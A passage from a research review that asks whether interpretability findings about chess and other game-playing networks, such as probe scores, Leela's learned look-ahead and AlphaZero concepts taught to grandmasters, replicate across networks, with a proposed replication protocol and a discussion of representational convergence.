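| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 0 | 1.41 |
| Carried probe, r² | Any invertible linear change | 1 | 1 |
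| Stitching A into B | Any that the stitch can undo | No penalty | Penalty only if B's later layers use v |

### Matching features without a list of concepts

All concept-specific measures require a concept chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders avoid this requirement by learning a dictionary of features without labels. A researcher could train one on each network and look for features that respond to the same positions.

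However, the dictionaries are unstable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable, so each dictionary had missed some features that another found. Two chess networks whose dictionaries share only 30% of their features could therefore still be identical. Dictionaries trained on smaller models had more features in common, so the problem may be milder in chess.

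Recent methods train one dictionary of features for several networks. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each network has its own encoder, which turns its activations into the shared features, and its own decoder, which turns the features back into activations. Training requires the features computed from one network to reconstruct the activations of all the others. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a similar method for language models, and half the time selects the active features using all the networks jointly. Both methods favour shared features, so a feature's presence in the common dictionary is not in itself evidence that the networks learned it independently.

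A better test is whether the dictionary also fits a network that wasn't used to train it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts the activations of four language models into a common space and trains one dictionary of 32,768 features there. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The overlap was the same for OLMo, a fifth model added after the dictionary was complete.

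Sparse dictionary features may also reveal agreement between networks that is not visible in their dense activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared nearest neighbours across networks and typically found more overlap with sparse features than with the original activations.

Chess researchers have built some of what this comparison needs. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained separate dictionaries for a chess model and an Othello model. Jiao and colleagues trained two for Maia-2, one per transformer block, on the output of the small network that follows attention. Each has 16,384 features, and for each of 93 labelled concepts, they checked how well the best feature identified it. Running that check on dictionaries from several networks would show which concepts have a dedicated feature in all of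 them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* compared four checkpoints of a 10-layer chess network, but by how many features were active at once, which doesn't show whether they were the same features.

### A protocol for AlphaZero-style networks

None of these measures has a natural cutoff for "the same". Training one recipe with two different seeds can supply a cutoff, because it shows how much the scores vary when only the seed changes. The following procedure compares two recipes, such as AlphaZero's and Leela's, for a fixed list of concepts. It takes less compute on small boards, so they are a good place to start.

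1. Train at least four networks with each recipe, changing only the seed. Four of each give 12 pairs within a recipe and 16 between recipes. The pairs overlap, so test for a difference by reassigning whole networks to the two groups. Eight networks split into two groups of four in 35 ways, which allows a p-value as low as 0.03. With three of each there are only 10 ways, and the result can't reach the usual 5% level.

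2. Choose the positions before looking at any results. Take one position per game, because shuffling assumes that the positions are interchangeable and neighbouring positions in a game are not. Use separate sets for training probes, fitting maps and testing. Add a test set in which the concept conflicts with whatever usually accompanies it.

3. Match checkpoints by playing strength and layers by relative depth. If the analysis searches for the best-matching layer instead, repeat the search in every shuffle.

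4. Rescale the activations to a common size and train the same probes with the same penalties on every network, on untrained copies and on the raw board. Correlate the grids of scores, report their average difference, and check whether each concept's grid matches its counterpart better than it matches the other concepts.

5. For each concept, correlate the probes' errors across networks. Then carry each probe to every other network through a fitted map, and divide its score by that of a probe trained there directly. A map that treats every square alike is the better choice for AlphaZero's design, since 10,000 positions supply 640,000 examples for its 66,000 weights.

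6. Compute calibrated linear CKA and Procrustes distance for the same layers, and report them separately from the results for the concepts.

7. Stitch the networks together with 1 × 1 convolutions trained by direct matching, and include stitches from untrained networks. Measure the change in both the policy and the value.

8. Compare the results between recipes with the spread within each recipe. Suppose that probes carried between seeds keep 85% to 94% of the score of a directly trained probe. If probes carried between recipes keep about 90%, the concept survives the change of recipe as well as it survives retraining. If they keep 60%, the recipe matters for that concept, however high the CKA. Decide in advance how large a shortfall would still count as a successful replication, because with so few networks a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

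The comparison is weaker with only one outside network, such as the single T30 run, because that network might be the least similar of the group by chance. The probability of this is one divided by the total number of networks, so reducing it to 5% would take 19 retrained networks plus the outside one.

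## Do findings that go beyond probing hold in other chess networks?

Probing tests whether a layer contains a concept chosen in advance. Researchers have also changed a chess network's activations to find out how it arrives at a move, and searched the activations for concepts that nobody had named. There is little evidence so far on whether these findings hold in other networks. The main studies of look-ahead all rely on one Leela network, and the best-known study of new concepts uses AlphaZero. Such findings might carry over better than probe scores do, because a mechanism that the network depends on can't be an artefact of a probe.

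### Look-ahead in one Leela network

McGrath and colleagues inferred from the mate-threat probes that AlphaZero's network considers at least the opponent's next move, but the probes couldn't show whether the network uses this information. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for look-ahead by interfering with a Leela network while it chose a move without search.

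The network is T82-768x15x24h-swa-5230000, a public transformer with 768 activations per square, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. The researchers fine-tuned it to consider only the current position, which makes it easier to alter a board without inventing a game that led to it.

They used Lichess puzzles with one winning move and a known best line. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and a smaller, weaker Leela network doesn't. They count each side's turn as one move, so the third move of a line is the player's second.

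In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. Activation patching tests this in four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the correct move.
2. Change one detail of the position, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the move no longer works. Run the network on the altered position and save its activations.
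3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer, replace the activations of one square with those saved from the altered position. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), have fallen. Repeat this for every square and layer.

The researchers chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. This focuses the test on whatever lets Leela solve puzzles that the weaker network can't.

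In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the largest effect came from patching the square where the first move lands. In the layers between, patching the square where the third move lands had a large effect. Jenner and colleagues found that patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

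### How the information reaches the first move

An attention head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square. In head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), the square of the first move often receives information from the square of the third. The weight for this transfer was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

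They also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers blocked these heads from taking information from that square. They kept only the weight linking it to the rook's starting square, so that the network could still process the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

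Finally, they trained a probe to identify the landing square of the third move. It scores each square y by comparing its activations with those of the first move's square:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c

Here h stands for a square's activations, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a constant. The probe predicted the right square in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

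Together, these tests are much stronger evidence of look-ahead than a probe score alone. A sceptic could still argue that the network recognises h4 as a good square for a rook in such positions without working through the moves. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what algorithm the network uses. They tested Leela only on difficult puzzles it solves, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

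### Two follow-ups on nearly the same weights

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. It uses the same fine-tuned weights and, for lines of three and five moves, the same puzzles, so it adds detail to the finding but does not replicate it in another network.

The study sorts puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most in type 112, where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the knight example. In type 111, where all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter instead. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head has a strong effect.

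In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% before they filtered the puzzles. The average effect of L12H12 therefore mostly reflects one kind of tactic. The corresponding head in another network could look much weaker on a different mix of puzzles, even if the mechanism were identical.

Results for later moves also depend on the type of puzzle. Patching the square of the fifth move has a strong effect in some types and almost none in others. Probe accuracy for the seventh move is low, though better than on a random network. Probes can detect the opponent's moves too, but patching the squares of those moves has no significant direct effect unless one of the player's moves lands on the same square.

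Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. In the follow-up, which includes 609 puzzles for studying alternative lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one continuation.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on the unmodified T82 network, which also takes the seven preceding positions as input. On 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, probes identified the third move with up to 90% accuracy, close to the original 92%. The finding therefore does not depend on the original study's fine-tuning. But the new study built on Jenner and colleagues' code, so an error in that code could affect both studies.

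### Solutions that the network finds and drops

The same study uses a version of the "logit lens", a method from research on language models, to see which move the network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. The method switches off the contributions of all later layers, and the policy head picks a move from the result. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. The study calls these "forgotten puzzles".

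The researchers ran the earlier tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed in them. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the move with up to 79% accuracy. They selected 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections.

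The researchers suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves, because most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. To test this, they used the 93 functions from Stockfish 8 that McGrath and colleagues had probed in AlphaZero, but they didn't train any probes. At each layer they computed

preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the concept's value. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that lowers it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

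The early and middle layers preferred moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. In AlphaZero, the probe score for threats falls in the late layers, but that score measures what the network represents rather than which moves it prefers. A network can represent a threat without choosing the move that makes it, or prefer moves that happen to improve king safety without representing king safety.

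The researchers then steered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering at layer 13 raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that a bias towards safe play contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had found each solution and then discarded it, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles generally reward aggressive play, so a network that plays more aggressively would solve more of them anyway.

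### What has been tested in other Leela networks

Of the findings in this section, the researchers checked only forgotten puzzles in other networks. They applied the logit lens to four more Leela checkpoints from several generations of training, with different widths and depths. In every one, the right answer to some puzzles appeared at a middle layer but was gone by the final layer.

This result holds across several networks, but they all come from the same project, and the researchers ran the causal tests only on T82. The gap could also arise partly by chance, because each layer's top move is another attempt at the puzzle. A network with 15 layers therefore has many opportunities to rank the right move first, even if its final move is wrong. In T82, the look-ahead tests make chance an unlikely explanation for most cases. A simple way to check the other networks would be to count how often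 a plausible wrong move also ranks first at a middle layer and then loses that rank.

Jenner and colleagues suggest that the transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues may also look ahead, since it has a similar design and strength, but they did not test this. They also mention studies that found look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These studies make it more plausible that look-ahead is common, but they don't show that another chess network uses the same mechanism.

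### Concepts that AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023, article 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that nobody had named. They collected positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, so that the concepts would reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied a best line and some inferior ones. The researchers assumed that a concept explains the choice and looked for a direction v in the activations that separates the lines. They minimised Σ|v_i| under the condition

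v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every depth t

where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations for the positions t moves into the better and the worse line. If the chosen line avoids something instead of achieving it, the inequality is reversed. As with Lomasov and colleagues' printed formula, a v of all zeros would solve this, so anyone repeating the search needs to add a requirement such as a minimum gap between the two sides.

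To check the method, Schut and colleagues applied a simpler version of it to labelled concepts. At the last layer before the two heads, the directions it found ordered unseen pairs of positions correctly 92% of the time for concepts from the Strategic Test Suite and 76% of the time for concepts from Stockfish.

The first of two filters removed 97.6% of the new directions. For each direction, the researchers selected positions that exemplified it and trained an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint to imitate the final network's moves on them. They kept the direction only if the checkpoint then did better on unseen examples of the same concept, and they compared this with training on random positions.

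The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and kept a direction if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. "Novel" here means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, as measured by AlphaZero's own activations, so some players may already know the idea.

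### What the grandmasters learned

Grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and two of four new ones afterwards.

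Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Overall, the score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. Every player improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle, and the first accounted for nearly half of the total gain. Some of the improvement could be because the second set of puzzles was different and possibly easier. The grandmasters may also have learned something about AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material for activity, rather than the specific concepts.

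The researchers could have separated these explanations by having a control group of players study AlphaZero's analysis of random positions, much as they did with the student network. A large control group would be hard to arrange with players this strong.

The study gives some evidence that people can learn from positions selected with these directions. This makes it less likely that the directions are meaningless, but doesn't show whether another network has them. The results from the student network don't show this either, because that network was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero and shared much of its training.

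Leela would allow a better test, since its networks and search are public. A researcher could run the whole procedure on two Leela networks from different training runs, fit a map between their activations, and check whether the directions from one network separate good lines from bad ones in the other. An easier first step would be to give Leela the puzzles printed in the preprint. If it chose AlphaZero's moves, the two programs would agree on how to play those positions, though possibly for different reasons.

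### Do sparse autoencoder features recur?

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* applies sparse autoencoders to a convolutional Leela network and builds on Schut and colleagues' comparison of lines of play. Each input combines the activations for the current position with those for a later position from either a good or an inferior line. The training encourages one group of features to capture what the two lines share and another to capture how they differ.

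The separation was only partly successful. The shared features would ideally carry no information about which line is better. A linear probe used each set of features to tell good lines from inferior ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the distinguishing features and 0.537 with the shared ones, though the paper's text gives the opposite order. Some shared features also responded to particular lines, like entries in a lookup table.

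The paper interprets a few hand-picked features, including one that seems related to protecting pieces and another to threats by rooks. These examples are suggestive, but the paper doesn't count how many features were equally clear, so they can't serve as a target for replication. It leaves comparing features across layers and checkpoints to future work. It also explains that any such comparison would be difficult because Leela flips the board when Black is to move, so one feature can look quite different for the two sides.

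Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on one chess model and one Othello model, so their results can't show whether features recur across chess networks. Other researchers have trained sparse dictionaries or close variants on Maia-2 and Maia-3, but no published study appears to match the features of one chess network with those of another. In one language model, most features changed when only the autoencoder's random seed changed, so anyone making that comparison would first have to retrain the autoencoder on the same chess network to see how many features change there.

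### Which networks the studies used, and what others can repeat

| Study | Network | Tested in another network |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Leela T82, fine-tuned to ignore earlier positions | Nothing |
| *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* | The same fine-tuned weights | Nothing |
| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* | Original T82 | Forgotten puzzles, in four other Leela checkpoints |
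| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero | Teachability, in earlier AlphaZero checkpoints |
| *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* | Convolutional Leela network | Number of active features, across checkpoints |

Outsiders can repeat all of these except the AlphaZero study. Leela's weights and the Lichess puzzles are public, as is the code for Jenner and colleagues' study, the forgotten-puzzle study and the autoencoder study. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. The original look-ahead experiments take about a day on a fast data-centre processor, and the extension to later moves took two days on a gaming graphics card.

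The obvious next test is to run the look-ahead experiments on another Leela transformer. Jenner and colleagues mention two newer and stronger ones, BT3 and BT4. Heads, like activations, are numbered arbitrarily, so a researcher would have to search the new network for a head with the same function as L12H12, using half of the puzzles to find it and the other half to measure its effect. The researcher should test both networks on the same puzzles and report results separately for each pattern of landing squares.

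Leela's older convolutional networks, including T30, have no attention heads to compare. Patching would still work, because each layer has separate activations for every square.

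## What does a successful or failed replication show about interpretability?

A successful replication supports a finding only to the extent that the same result would have been unlikely if the finding were false. Suppose that a probe reads a concept from AlphaZero's activations. The score may reflect something the network learned about chess, or it may be an artefact of the probe, the positions or the network's design. A researcher who gives these explanations even odds repeats the test on a second network, and it succeeds. The probability that the finding is real is then

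P(real | success) = p / (p + q)

where p is the chance of success if the finding is real, and q is the chance of success if it is an artefact. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the result is 0.9/1.7, or 53%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. If controls cut q to 0.2, the result is 0.9/1.1, or 82%.

| Test | p | q | Real, after a success | Real, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few controls | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
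| Good controls | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Good controls, weak probe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% | 38% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. It would take about 13 independent successes with few controls to match one with good controls. In practice even 13 might not be enough, because they wouldn't be independent. If skip connections produce the score, they will produce it in every network that has them.

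### Why a real concept might reappear

A successful replication can have several explanations, even after controls have ruled out an artefact. Strong play may require the concept, or the two networks may share training data, inputs or a design that favours learning it.

Ladders in Go illustrate why a network's inputs matter when interpreting a probe's results. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a single distant stone. Leela Zero, an open-source Go network, receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is. Researchers who altered its activations traced its evaluation of simple ladders largely to one of its 256 channels in the first five layers. KataGo, a stronger Go program, receives information about ladders as an input, so a probe that found ladders in KataGo would be little evidence that Go networks learn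 to recognise them on their own.

Mistakes that two networks share can reveal more about how they work than knowledge they share, because the game rewards correct judgement but doesn't force any particular error. One attack makes the Go program KataGo misjudge large circular groups of stones, and it also works to some extent on Leela Zero. This suggests that the two networks judge such groups in a similar way, though that could be because their designs are similar.

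### What a failure can mean

If a probe finds a concept in AlphaZero but not in a second network, the second network may lack the concept, or it may encode it in a form that no linear probe can detect. The probe may also have had too strong a regularization penalty or too few training positions. Or the concept's label may reflect the judgment of one engine's programmers. Stockfish's threats score, for example, depends on how many points its programmers gave each threat.

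To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can use a neural probe with a control task, loosen the penalty, add more positions, and train a separate probe for each kind of threat. A low score is not good evidence that the concept is absent until they have run these tests.

In the last row of the table, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 38% if the probe detects a real concept only half the time, and to 11% if the probe detects it 90% of the time.

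### Concepts that a Hex player doesn't need

A network can also lack a concept because its training never made the concept useful. One example comes from Hex, a game in which two players fill cells and try to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero-style networks that the researcher Jones had trained on a 9 × 9 board.

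Researchers tested nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. One is the bridge, a pattern in which two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells, so the opponent can't block both. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards and trained a linear probe on every layer. As a control, they shuffled the cells at random, in the same way for every board. This keeps the information on the board but destroys the geometry that gives the patterns their meaning.

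The researchers also built positions in which the network would lose unless it used the concept. By the end of training, the network could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still played useless moves in 25% of the relevant tests. Probes also detected the dead-cell concepts less well.

This is probably because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won position isn't penalized. Its chess training also rewards only the result. A very strong chess network could therefore lack a human concept that helps players finish won games efficiently, and that absence would not be evidence about the probe's quality.

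Lovering and colleagues repeated the main analyses on three more of Jones's networks, with different depths and widths. In the main network, probes worked best in the final layers for patterns that decide the game immediately, and in the middle layers for patterns with a longer-term use. Networks with two and four layers showed the same tendency, although a two-layer network barely has middle layers. All four networks came from the same developer, so this is weaker evidence than a replication on another developer's network.

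The researchers see a similar order in the published AlphaZero plots for chess, where check becomes clearest in later layers than material imbalance does. Their comparison is informal, and the original study did not sort its concepts this way. The Hex result has the advantage that the network's first layer connects every cell to every activation, so distance on the board can't delay a concept to later layers as it does in AlphaZero's chess network.

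In Hex, the behavioural tests also improved before the probe scores did. The search found the right moves first, and the network then learned to predict them. So a replication that probes an early checkpoint could report that a concept is missing even though the full program, using search, already plays moves consistent with it.

### The same probes on two Go networks

Outside chess, researchers have run the same set of probes on two networks from different projects. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used about 9,500 Go games with move-by-move comments by human reviewers. Their probes predicted from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a Go term such as "ko" (a repeating capture) or "atari" (a threat to capture).

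One network was trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at about 1900 Elo on a Go server. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger network trained by self-play. The researchers scored each probe by ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random comment containing a given word above a random comment without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Across words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97.

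Much of the 0.97 correlation between the two networks' scores may come from the words themselves. "Pincer", which names a distinctive corner pattern, scored 0.91 on both networks, while "up", which has many ordinary meanings, scored 0.56 and 0.58. "Pincer" would be easier to predict with any reasonable probe, possibly even on the raw board. Tomlin and colleagues report that an untrained copy of the imitation network gave significantly lower scores, so training improved the predictions. They don't report the correlation between the untrained and trained scores, which would show how much of the 0.97 comes from the task.

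The study also included 60 control words with no special meaning in Go. Go terms were more predictable overall, but "opponents", a control word, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. The researchers attribute the high scores to the word's correlation with real Go concepts.

The self-play network scored higher than the imitation network on "ko" (0.86 against 0.80), "eye" (0.73 against 0.67) and "atari" (0.73 against 0.69). Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the inputs may explain the differences, since the networks receive information about ko and liberties (the empty points next to a group) in different forms. This explanation doesn't fit atari well. A group is in atari when it has one liberty left, and the imitation network scored lower even though it receives the number of liberties directly.

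Another difference in the inputs, which may matter more, is that the self-play network also receives earlier positions. These reveal the move just played, which is usually what the comments are about. This could also explain the self-play network's advantage on "overplay", a term for an overly aggressive move. Giving the imitation network's probe the last move as an extra input would test this explanation.

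A word in a comment is an indirect sign of a concept, because reviewers often leave an obvious atari unmentioned, and they mention patterns that never appeared on the board. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* cites earlier work on a related problem, in which language models that play Go recommended appropriate moves but misused the terms in their explanations.

### Do capable networks converge?

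In the calculation, p depends on how often real concepts reappear in other networks. According to the universality hypothesis, they usually do. In 2015, Li and colleagues compared separately trained image networks neuron by neuron and found that some features reappeared reliably while others did not. In 2020, Olah and colleagues speculated that analogous features form across models and tasks.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious version, that networks trained on different data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

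Huh and colleagues' best evidence within one type of data comes from 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training sets. Models that did well on more tasks resembled each other more, while weak models varied. Language models that were better at predicting text also had more in common with vision models. They measured this using captioned images from Wikipedia, checking how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model matched those of its caption in a language model. The score rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

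The critics dispute how much of this similarity is convergence. When Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry such as CKA, but models still agreed on which items are close together. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on neighbourhoods but not on distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* similarly notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

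Models may also agree on neighbours only coarsely. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million, and the share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, both models may pick a car as the neighbour of a car because nothing closer is available. When there are millions of items, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

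Models that share a design can agree without having learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that matching activations may be spurious correlations, and that representations should be analyzed by what they do in a task.

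Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree partly because they test agreement of different strengths, since two networks can have the same neighbours without having the same distances between them. The fall in agreement on larger sets is at least partly a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. They also attribute the loss of the CKA trend to correcting the best score over all pairs of layers. At a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected trend kept its sign, so they consider global convergence an open question.

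*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates shared relations between items from shared distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it found convergence in minimum spanning trees, which connect all items by the shortest total length, and presented this as global structure. They reply that about 88% of the tree edges shared by vision and language models link an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local result.

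Chess networks fit some of the conditions for convergence well. The mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues assumes that each type of data preserves all the information about the underlying events. Captions leave out much of an image, but a FEN string and a stack of grids can describe exactly the same chess position. Two chess networks are also more like two vision models than like a vision model and a language model, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same data type stayed high on larger datasets. Playing chess well is also hard, which should leave fewer solutions for networks to learn.

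The proof also doesn't cover AlphaZero, because it concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. In those networks, the similarity of two items a and b approaches log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. AlphaZero instead learns to predict moves and results. Huh and colleagues also expect convergence only from systems that perform many tasks, and warn that special-purpose systems, which would include chess networks, may rely on shortcuts. They add that researchers' shared preferences and hardware can make systems alike, which applies to Leela, a project that set out to copy AlphaZero.

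The debate over the Platonic representation hypothesis gives no good reason to set p at 0.9 for every chess concept. A high value is plausible for coarse facts that affect most games, such as who has more material, but the evidence from images and text suggests a lower value for finer distinctions.

### Several explanations for one network

A replication can also succeed without showing which explanation of the network is right. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, the player's own material m and the opponent's material t. A linear probe can read the difference d = m − t perfectly. If another network's layer stores m and d instead, a linear probe can read t just as well, since t = m − d. Probes for all three quantities score 1 on both networks, so the scores don't show which two quantities each layer stores.

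One researcher might conclude that the networks count each side's pieces and then subtract, and another that they track the player's own pieces and the balance between the two sides. Repeating the probes on a hundred networks would not show which explanation is right.

An intervention could tell the two networks apart. If the researcher raises m and leaves the other stored number unchanged, the balance changes in the first network but not in the second. If later layers use the balance to evaluate positions, the evaluation also changes only in the first network. The replication should therefore repeat an experiment for which the explanations imply different results.

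Similarly, explanations of a real network can vary while the network stays the same. Klein's equally accurate probes depended to different degrees on gender, and sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds found different features in the same language model. Koepke and colleagues also cite studies of the reverse, in which networks behave alike although their internal representations don't match.

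A feature may fail to reappear in a second network for reasons unrelated to that network. For a claim about a mechanism, agreement on the predicted effect of an intervention matters more than agreement on feature names.

### Weights, criteria and null results

The Platonic debate moved quickly because outsiders could repeat the analyses, which they can't do for AlphaZero. Huh and colleagues published their code and used many public models, so Koepke and colleagues could rerun the original set-up two years later with newer language models. They found that the reported rise in alignment levels off.

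Both board-game studies released their code. Lovering and colleagues also used public networks and reported that all their experiments took about 24 hours on a gaming graphics card. Their error bars cover three seeds for the experiments, but each network came from a single training run. When such a paper reports "three seeds", it helps to check whether the seeds varied the probes or the network's training.

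Fixing the criteria in advance is less common. Shi and colleagues registered some of their tests before running them and labelled others as exploratory. The registered tests confirmed their main predictions in simple theoretical models. They report in the introduction that results on ordinary trained networks, which fall outside their theorems' assumptions, contradicted several predictions. In chess, by contrast, neither the analysis of AlphaZero's second training run nor the Leela study specifies how different the plots would have to be to count as a failure.

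Unreported failures weaken even a well-controlled test. Suppose controls cut an artefact's chance of success to 20%, but a researcher tries five independent set-ups and publishes if any of them works. An artefact now has a 67% chance of being published (1 − 0.8⁵), while a real finding is almost certain to be. A published success then raises the probability that the finding is real from 50% to only 60%, compared with 82% for a success in a single planned test. Publishing all five results would give readers the missing information.

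Researchers do publish some null results, such as Pálsson and Björnsson's finding about the untrained baseline. McGrath and colleagues included plots for concepts that never became predictable, so a replication could contradict their results by finding that those concepts are predictable.

Papers also tend to drop a claim's conditions when they repeat it. Koepke and colleagues observe that papers citing the Platonic hypothesis typically leave out that its evidence for images and text came from 1,024 images, each paired with one caption. The same can easily happen to a chess finding, for instance when "linear probes predict Stockfish's score" is repeated as "AlphaZero understands chess as humans do".

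### What makes chess a favourable test

Chess removes one of the main difficulties in concept research because a program can compute many labels exactly. In their Go study, Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks for words in the game commentary and for four board patterns, including walls and ladders, which they labeled using rules. Probes for the patterns had an average ROC AUC of 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words. As the researchers point out, noisy labels account for much of that gap. A low score would be far harder to interpret if chess studies had to rely on commentary.

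A second advantage of chess is that researchers can measure a concept's importance by its effect on playing strength. Pálsson and Björnsson chose chess partly for this reason, and this measure distinguished the bishop pair from the knight pair when probe scores did not. For most concepts in a language model, there is no comparable measure of what the model loses without them, and retraining a large model without one concept would be very expensive.

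However, Elo reflects only play that changes results, so a network could ignore dead cells in Hex, or waste moves in a won chess game, without lowering its rating.

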